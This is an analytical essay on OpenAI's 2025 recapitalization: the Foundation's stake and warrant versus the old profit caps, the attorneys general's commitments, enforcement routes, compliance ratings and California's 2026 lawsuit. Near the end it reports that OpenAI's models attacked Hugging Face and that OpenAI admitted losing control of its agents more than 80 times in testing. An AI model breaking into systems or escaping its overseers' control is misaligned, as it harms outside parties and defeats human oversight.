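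Microsoft's accounts are harder to dismiss. According to a post on bubbles.town about Microsoft's quarterly report, the company still held about 27% around the end of March, the same as at the closing. Perhaps OpenAI Group had not yet issued most of the new shares. OpenAI Group's registration document for its public offering should settle the matter when it becomes public.

Dilution does not make the Foundation poorer if new investors pay a fair price, because the company receives their money. For example, Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell in the recapitalization, but Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion in net gains on the investment over nine months, mainly because of that change.

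Microsoft ended up with a slightly larger stake in the company than the Foundation, even though Microsoft's return had been capped and the Foundation had been entitled to everything above the caps. At the closing, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. By then it had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025).

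### What the profit caps might have been worth

Besides its claim to profits above the caps, the nonprofit had a small ordinary stake under the old terms. Not For Private Gain puts that stake at about 2%, based on a 2023 news report.

A simplified example shows when those terms would have been better than 26% of the shares. Let C be the total the company pays out before the caps take full effect, and let V be the total it pays out over its lifetime. Under the old terms, the nonprofit receives 2% of payouts up to C and everything after that, so if V is larger than C, it receives 0.02C + (V − C). With a 26% stake, it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when 0.74V = 0.98C, so the old terms are better once V is more than about 1.32 times C.

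The table shows the result if C is $1 trillion. That number is only an illustration, and the example leaves out the warrant.

| Lifetime payout (V) | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | 26% of the payout |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | About $344 billion | About $344 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
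| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are therefore far better for the Foundation if OpenAI is a moderate success, and far worse if it is an extraordinary one. Which terms are better overall depends on how likely extraordinary success is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI pays out half of C and a 10% chance that it pays out ten times C. The new terms would give the Foundation more money nine times out of ten, but the old terms would be worth more than twice as much on average. With these two payouts, the old terms are worth more on average whenever the chance of the larger one is above about 2%.

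The exchange is awkward for OpenAI's leaders because the more they believe their own forecasts about AGI, the worse it looks for the charity. Sceptics who think OpenAI is overvalued should be more pleased with it, since they expect that the profits the Foundation gave up will never exist.

The warrant returns part of what the Foundation would lose in the extraordinary outcome, but apparently not most of it. It pays nothing until the share price rises tenfold, which would make the company worth at least $5 trillion. Above that price, the Foundation's stake would grow with the share price, up to a limit. If the warrant covers between 10% and 22% of the company, as the tax filing suggests, that limit is between a third and two-fifths of the company, even without other dilution. Under the old terms, the nonprofit's share of a sufficiently large payout would have approached 100%.

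**Why the size of the caps matters.** OpenAI has not published C, and the available clues point to very different values. One is the $92 billion return that Microsoft's president projected in 2023. If that was Microsoft's cap, its shares were already worth about $43 billion more than the cap on the day of the closing. (A share price reflects profits that investors expect in the future, so this does not mean the nonprofit was about to receive $43 billion.)

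The caps may also have been rising. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), an anonymous web page, repeats a report that OpenAI had changed them to increase by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply them by about 15 in 15 years. If C was $300 billion in 2025 and the caps stayed fixed, the old terms would be better for the nonprofit once lifetime payouts passed about $400 billion, which is less than OpenAI's valuation at the closing. If the caps instead rose for 15 years, payouts would have to pass about $6 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up something very valuable if the caps were fixed, but if they were rising, it might have waited decades for that money and never received it.

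Not For Private Gain would therefore be pleased if the shares and warrant together were worth about as much as the old rights, based on the financial projections OpenAI showed investors. It thinks this is unlikely, and would otherwise consider the deal "a loss for the public". This test is sensible, but nobody outside the negotiations can apply it without the caps, the projections and the terms of the warrant.

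The best argument on the other side is timing. Taylor wrote that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Money to protect people from the risks of AI may do much more good before AGI than after it. A charity could reasonably accept a lower average return to get money it can spend sooner, though we can't tell from this how much lower.

### Musk's bid and the price of control

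In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously refused. Taylor said that OpenAI was not for sale and that Musk was trying to disrupt a competitor.

The board had good reasons to refuse even a generous price. Musk owned a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI, and a sale would have ended the charity's control over the development of AGI. A charity's directors must consider whether a sale would serve its purpose, even when a company's directors would have to accept the highest bid.

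The bid from Musk's group still made the nonprofit's reported stake look low. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion under the plan to end its control. Musk's group was offering more than three times as much.

The bid covered the nonprofit's financial interest, its right to profits above the caps and its power over the business together, so the value of control alone cannot be worked out from it. Musk may also have been willing to pay extra to weaken a competitor, or may have made the offer partly to make the restructuring harder. The rejected offer shows what one bidder said it would pay, which may be more or less than the assets were worth.

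OpenAI became much more valuable between Musk's $97.4 billion bid and the October 2025 conversion, so the higher value of the Foundation's stake, $130 billion, doesn't show that the nonprofit got a good price. The bid equalled 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 29% of the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly discussing with investors in early 2025. The second comparison is probably fairer because it is closer in time to the bid, and 29% is not much more than the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation also received a warrant and kept its power to appoint directors and its safety committee's veto, none of which it would have had after a sale to Musk.

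The final terms were also better for the nonprofit than the reported terms of the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain calculates that a $30 billion stake would have been between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. By October 2025 the nonprofit had a larger percentage and had given up less control. Either the original offer was too low or the attorneys general negotiated well, and quite possibly both.

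### Who judged the price fair

OpenAI defends the price mainly by citing the board's unanimous vote and the advice of independent financial advisers, whose valuation it has not published. It also writes that the Foundation is positioned to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft held a larger stake at closing, so this claim depends on the warrant paying out, or on Microsoft selling shares or being diluted more than the Foundation.

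Delaware's review is better evidence because Jennings had no stake in the company. Her office's financial adviser, Moelis & Company, was to help "fully analyze the proposed transaction". One of her three stated aims was to make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

The Delaware Department of Justice did not include a valuation from Moelis in its announcement or explain how it had weighed the profit caps. None of the eight OpenAI commitments it listed sets the size of the Foundation's stake or the terms of its warrant. Jennings presumably would have objected if her advisers had found the price clearly unfair, but her decision not to object is consistent with a wide range of prices, including some well below what a tougher negotiator might have got.

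It is also unclear what the Foundation received for giving up management of the business, because OpenAI has never published separate prices for control and for the profits above the caps. If the old financial rights alone were worth 26% of the company plus the warrant, the Foundation gave up control for nothing. Critics might say that no price would have been enough, but anyone who thinks control can be priced would need that breakdown to know whether the Foundation was paid for it.

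Based on the public numbers, I think the Foundation did well compared with what OpenAI first offered, but probably poorly compared with what it would have received if AGI proved as profitable as the 2019 structure anticipated. I would change the second judgement if the caps really were rising by 20% a year.

### Whether money gives the Foundation influence

Since the Foundation's power to choose directors comes from its Class N shares, its ordinary shares mainly provide money. The Foundation could use that money to gain some influence, by paying staff to oversee the company or outside researchers to test its models. But it does not have enough to steer OpenAI Group by spending. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report that the company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, over twice the value of the Foundation's entire stake. The Foundation also cannot easily sell most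 of that stake before a public offering.

The stake may also influence the Foundation's safety decisions. If the safety committee stopped a release and the share price fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper at November's valuation, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The rule against considering shareholders' profits on safety issues is harder to apply when the shareholder is a charity, because a committee member might see the $13 billion as money for curing diseases, and therefore as part of the mission.

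Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could reward speed. How strongly it does so depends on its unpublished terms. If only the share price in 2040 counts, releasing a model a few months early doesn't help the Foundation unless the early release makes the company permanently more valuable. If the Foundation can collect as soon as the price passes the target, a brief rise would be enough, and the incentive to hurry would be stronger.

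By November 2026 the share price was already about twice its level at the closing, so it would need to grow by roughly 12% a year to reach the tenfold target by 2040. That growth is far from certain. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier.

The warrant may reward risk more than speed. Its holder gains from a very high share price but loses nothing extra if the price collapses, so its estimated value more than doubles when volatility rises from 40% to 60%. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it the opposite incentive, because it would lose a great deal of money if the company failed.

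The old terms gave the nonprofit, if anything, a stronger financial incentive to take risks, because it would have become rich only if OpenAI made more money than almost any company in history. The coalition's objection to the warrant therefore also applies to the profit caps it wanted to keep. But the old structure guarded against this incentive better, because it required the people running the business to put the mission first in every decision.

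### The Foundation's grants

On the day of the deal, the Foundation pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for "AI resilience", its term for technical work that reduces AI's risks and helps society benefit from AI. The pledge equals about 15% of the Foundation's reported wealth at the end of 2025.

So far its spending has been much smaller. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes, or roughly 0.02% of its wealth. Nearly all of this may have come from a single $40.5 million round described by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The restructuring closed only two months before the end of the year, so the 2025 total is weak evidence of how much the Foundation will give in later years.

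In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, according to Longterm Wiki. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. That is a large increase and roughly in line with the plan. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfil its original pledge.

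The OpenAI Foundation now lists three main programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Orson Aguilar of EyesOnOpenAI asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The health grants are unlikely to show which it is, because disease research rarely threatens OpenAI's business.

The AI resilience programme is a better test. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid funding research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's models and prefer job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. A grant to researchers who then found a reason to delay OpenAI's next model would be good evidence against that suspicion, even if it lowered the value of the Foundation's shares.

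## Who can enforce the commitments

The Foundation's directors decide how to spend its money and when to use its powers over OpenAI Group. If the company broke a contract with the Foundation, such as the one that gives the safety committee its approval right, the Foundation could sue. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company they would be suing, so someone outside OpenAI would probably have to act on a serious breach.

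In practice, the power to enforce OpenAI's commitments rests mostly with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Stockholders have a narrow right to sue, and donors and the public have almost none.

### Charity law

Charity law makes Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta responsible for enforcing the duties of the Foundation's board, so they can act against the board without an agreement with OpenAI. California's Supervision Act gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property, so Bonta or a successor could challenge the October 2025 exchange of assets as late as 2035.

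These powers apply to the Foundation. OpenAI Group isn't a charity, so if an attorney general thought it was neglecting the mission, they would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duty by allowing this. Suppose OpenAI Group lobbied against a safety law because complying would be expensive. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but its board might answer that dismissing them would harm the mission more than the lobbying did. Courts usually defer to a board's judgment on such questions unless its members had a personal interest or acted in bad faith. An attorney general would have a much better case if the Foundation's directors had sold its shares cheaply to a friend.

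The two officials had the most influence under charity law before the deal closed, when they could still object to it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit and labour groups, had argued for more than a year that they should make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, according to LAist. The coalition cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer whose conversion in the 1990s paid for two new foundations.

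Bonta and Jennings negotiated conditions instead. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* reported that the coalition, which the foundation helps lead, commended Bonta for listening. The coalition was still concerned about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation of its assets.

### The California memorandum

The memorandum of understanding that Bonta's office signed with OpenAI works much like a contract. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, and OpenAI made commitments in return. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves any disputes. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own after going public. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without a court's permission.

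If OpenAI broke the memorandum, the attorney general would have to sue, prove the breach and ask for a remedy. The memorandum sets no fines, and because it is not a court order, a judge could not hold OpenAI in contempt for breaking it.

There is also some doubt about whom the agreement binds. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of the commitments concern what OpenAI Group will do. A court could probably order the Foundation to use its control over the company to make it comply, but that would work only while the Foundation had control. If the Foundation gave up its Class N shares, it might no longer be able to keep promises it had made on the company's behalf.

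Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

The attorney general cannot veto any of these changes, but the notice gives him time to ask a court to stop one, most likely under charity law. Three weeks is short compared with the 2025 review, which took more than a year. However, the three weeks do not start until the Foundation has provided all the material facts, so OpenAI could not use up the time by sending a vague letter and answering questions slowly.

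He can also hire experts and charge the Foundation for them. Not For Private Gain mentions this right but omits its main limit, that the experts must be helping him review one of the four changes. For example, the Foundation would not have to pay for an engineer to examine how the safety committee had handled a release. The paragraph on experts also covers the cost of "making the determination", an odd phrase because the memorandum gives the attorney general nothing to determine. The phrase might help him argue that both sides expected his opinion to matter, but it is weak support for a veto.

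The attorney general relies on meetings for routine oversight. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". This could be more useful than the notice rule, because most ways OpenAI might neglect its mission would not involve a merger or an amendment to its certificate. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings happen or what they cover.

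Bonta gave up very little in return. He promised not to object on the condition that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit and that OpenAI had not left out any material facts. He also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". If he found that OpenAI had misled his office about the value of the profit caps, for instance, he could argue that his promise no longer applied. Undoing the deal would be harder, because investors have committed another $122 billion to OpenAI since the closing.

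### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, which announced that she would not oppose the conversion, on the condition that OpenAI keep its commitments. If OpenAI broke one, her most natural response would be to object and sue under charity law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could do the same, but he could also sue for breach of his memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

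OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain compared them and found only two California commitments without a Delaware counterpart: keeping the headquarters in California and holding charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians. The Delaware document also provides for 21 days' notice, regular meetings and experts at the nonprofit's expense.

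Because two attorneys general can enforce the commitments, one can still act if the other's priorities change. Both are elected, and either might lose interest in OpenAI or come to see it mainly as a large employer. The California memorandum begins with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state.

### Stockholders

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for breaching their balancing duty. While the company is unlisted, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares. At OpenAI Group's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2% stake is worth about $25 billion. Microsoft, SoftBank and the Foundation each own enough. Smaller stockholders could combine their shares, but very few groups of employees could reach $25 billion.

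Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A public offering would therefore cut the minimum holding from about $25 billion to $2 million. Far more investors could then sue the directors. For example, a university endowment that cared about AI safety could buy enough shares to do so. Going public would probably also make OpenAI care more about its share price, as critics worry.

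A shareholder that sued to enforce the directors' balancing duty would have trouble winning, because the duty leaves directors so much discretion. The threat of lawsuits might also push directors towards profit, since most investors care more about returns than about the mission.

A stockholder with a single share might be able to sue to enforce the mission-only rule for safety and security. The rule comes from OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, and section 367 covers only suits about the balancing duty. No court has decided whether such a suit is allowed, and the stockholder would be asking directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests, including the stockholder's own.

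### Donors and the public

A donor usually cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose. Donated money belongs to the charity, and the attorney general is responsible for ensuring the charity uses it properly. But a donor who set written conditions or created a trust may be able to enforce those terms.

Members of the public generally can't sue a charity merely because they are among its beneficiaries. Under Delaware's statute, OpenAI Group's directors similarly owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the company's public benefit. Someone harmed by an OpenAI model could sue over that harm, but not over a breach of OpenAI's mission.

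The public can ask an attorney general to act, as EyesOnOpenAI has done repeatedly. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reported the coalition's request for an investigation of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, the chipmaker in which Altman and other OpenAI leaders own shares. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition warned that the problem would remain "a potential liability" for investors until Bonta intervened. A private person can also sue on California's behalf, but only with the attorney general's permission.

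A dissenting director of the Foundation might have a better chance of enforcing the commitments. Under the original bylaws, the directors are also the nonprofit's only members, and Delaware generally lets members sue on a corporation's behalf. If those bylaws still apply, Christiano or Kolter could bring a case without asking an attorney general. The other directors could respond by voting to remove whoever sued.

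### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk got further than any other private person in trying to enforce OpenAI's original promises. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion. He eventually asked for that money to go to the nonprofit.

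The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict she could reject. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and she accepted its finding. Musk appealed.

Claims like these have a filing deadline, which generally runs from when the plaintiff knew or should have known about the wrong. Musk filed the case in August 2024, more than five years after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

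Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so the outcome does not vindicate OpenAI's conduct. If Musk won his appeal on the deadline for suing, a court would still have to decide that question.

Musk's case leaves the attorneys general free to act, because they were not parties to it and California's attorney general has a separate, longer deadline to sue. The case also did not decide whether OpenAI was keeping the October 2025 commitments, since Musk's claims depended on what the founders had promised him years earlier.

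The private lawsuit failed because it was filed too late, but the trial produced much of what the public knows about those commitments, and the case made more information public than the restructuring agreements had. Kolter testified about the two formal requests for delays, and Taylor described the nonprofit as a grantmaker in his testimony. Documents from the case included details of the directors' outside investments.

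### The compliance record after one year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated each of 20 commitments. Its authors came from two organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The table shows how many commitments received each rating.

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters, Class N control, the mission, publishing the Charter, the safety committee's power to halt releases |
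| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties, charitable assets, Class N approvals, the safety committee's place in the nonprofit, its chair's rights, meetings with the states, 21 days' notice, training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policy and independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule on safety, resources for the nonprofit, an independent majority on the company's board |
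| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director, the annual report |

The coalition did not rate OpenAI as definitely noncompliant on anything. Christiano's appointment a few days later fulfilled the commitment to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

The largest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means there was no public evidence of a breach. Some of these commitments would be hard to break secretly, such as the notice rule, since a new mission or a sale of the company would become public. Compliance with others is almost impossible to check from outside. For example, OpenAI could have cancelled the contract behind the safety committee's approval right, and the coalition would have had no way to know. Bonta's office would know more, because it receives that contract.

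The commitments with the clearest evidence of compliance tend to be the easiest to keep. OpenAI can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and leave the Charter on its website at almost no cost. The three ratings of "potentially noncompliant" are all for commitments that would require it to spend money, give up revenue or accept more independent scrutiny. This may mean that OpenAI is less likely to keep commitments that are harder to meet, but these three are also the vaguest, which makes it easier for a critic to find fault with them.

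The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 was harsher. It concluded that, on nonprofit control, OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not the intent, which seems fair given how much the two boards overlap. EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote the report card, because it refers to a letter its writers sent Bonta in May 2026 arguing that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

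Their verdict on safety is less reliable. They wrote that OpenAI had dismantled safety teams since the restructuring and named four: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. But by their own account the dismantling took place over about two years, so it began before the agreements existed. They also wrote that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but it only obliges OpenAI Group to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs. A board that never asked for staff might be neglecting its duty to the mission without breaking this commitment.

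### The annual report on the mission

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This goes further than Delaware's statute, which requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders every two years but not to publish anything.

The first report was due around 28 October 2026, counting from the closing. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is unclear whether it has since.

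Even if the report is on time, it might reveal little about nonprofit control. OpenAI writes it, and the memorandum does not require it to cover compliance with the other commitments or the safety committee's decisions. OpenAI could fill it with medical discoveries and the number of people who use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain therefore listed eight topics it wanted the report to cover, including how the committee had used its authority and how directors had handled conflicts between their two boards. It also asked for specific figures on the support the committee receives, so that outsiders could compare them from year to year.

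### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face. He served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

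The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Apart from what OpenAI has admitted, the state still has to prove these allegations.

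Bonta based the suit on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to OpenAI Group directly, so he does not have to show that the Foundation's directors failed to supervise it. He also does not have to prove what any director was thinking, as he would under the mission-only rule. This makes the case easier to prove, but it also means that California could have brought much the same case against an AI company with no nonprofit parent.

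Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant, so his lawyers could ask what the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings and what it did about them. Any penalties the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets that Bonta is also responsible for protecting, so an order to improve testing would serve the mission better than a large fine.

The complaint also casts doubt on how well the memorandum's information rights have worked. According to Bonta's lawyers, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. They accuse it of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. If a subpoena did not get that information, quarterly meetings probably did not either.

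Other states have relied on similar laws or on public pressure. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection and public nuisance law over harm to ChatGPT users. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Eight attorneys general sued in October over the safety of OpenAI's products, especially for young users, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Delaware is not known to have acted to enforce its Statement of No Objection.

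### The case for stronger enforcement

Three days after California sued, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of large technology companies, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). The report compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their different legal structures affected what they did. Lévesque concluded that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interests, so she devoted part of the report to ways of enforcing their missions.

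Her conclusion is too sweeping for OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch. But her argument for enforcement does not depend on companies always choosing profit. OpenAI went from a charity to a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation, and investors' demands helped cause both changes. If a company can renegotiate its structure whenever it needs more money, someone outside it has to be willing to defend the mission.

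The attorneys general of California and Delaware say they are holding OpenAI to its commitments. When the deal closed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He also promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, in a statement that Not For Private Gain quoted. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable" in the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement.

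Thirteen months later, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If he is right, the concessions did not ensure what he had said they would. But he investigated and sued within four months of OpenAI's disclosure, which is fairly quick for a state government and supports his promise to keep watching.

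Bonta's office acted only after the models had attacked another company, and it is still investigating what happened. To enforce the commitments better, the state would need to learn about problems earlier. It could ask, for example, for regular reports on the safety committee's decisions and for the right to charge OpenAI for experts to examine them. Bonta could seek such terms in a settlement of the lawsuit. If the court made them part of an order, a judge could punish OpenAI for breaking them without the state having to bring a new case.
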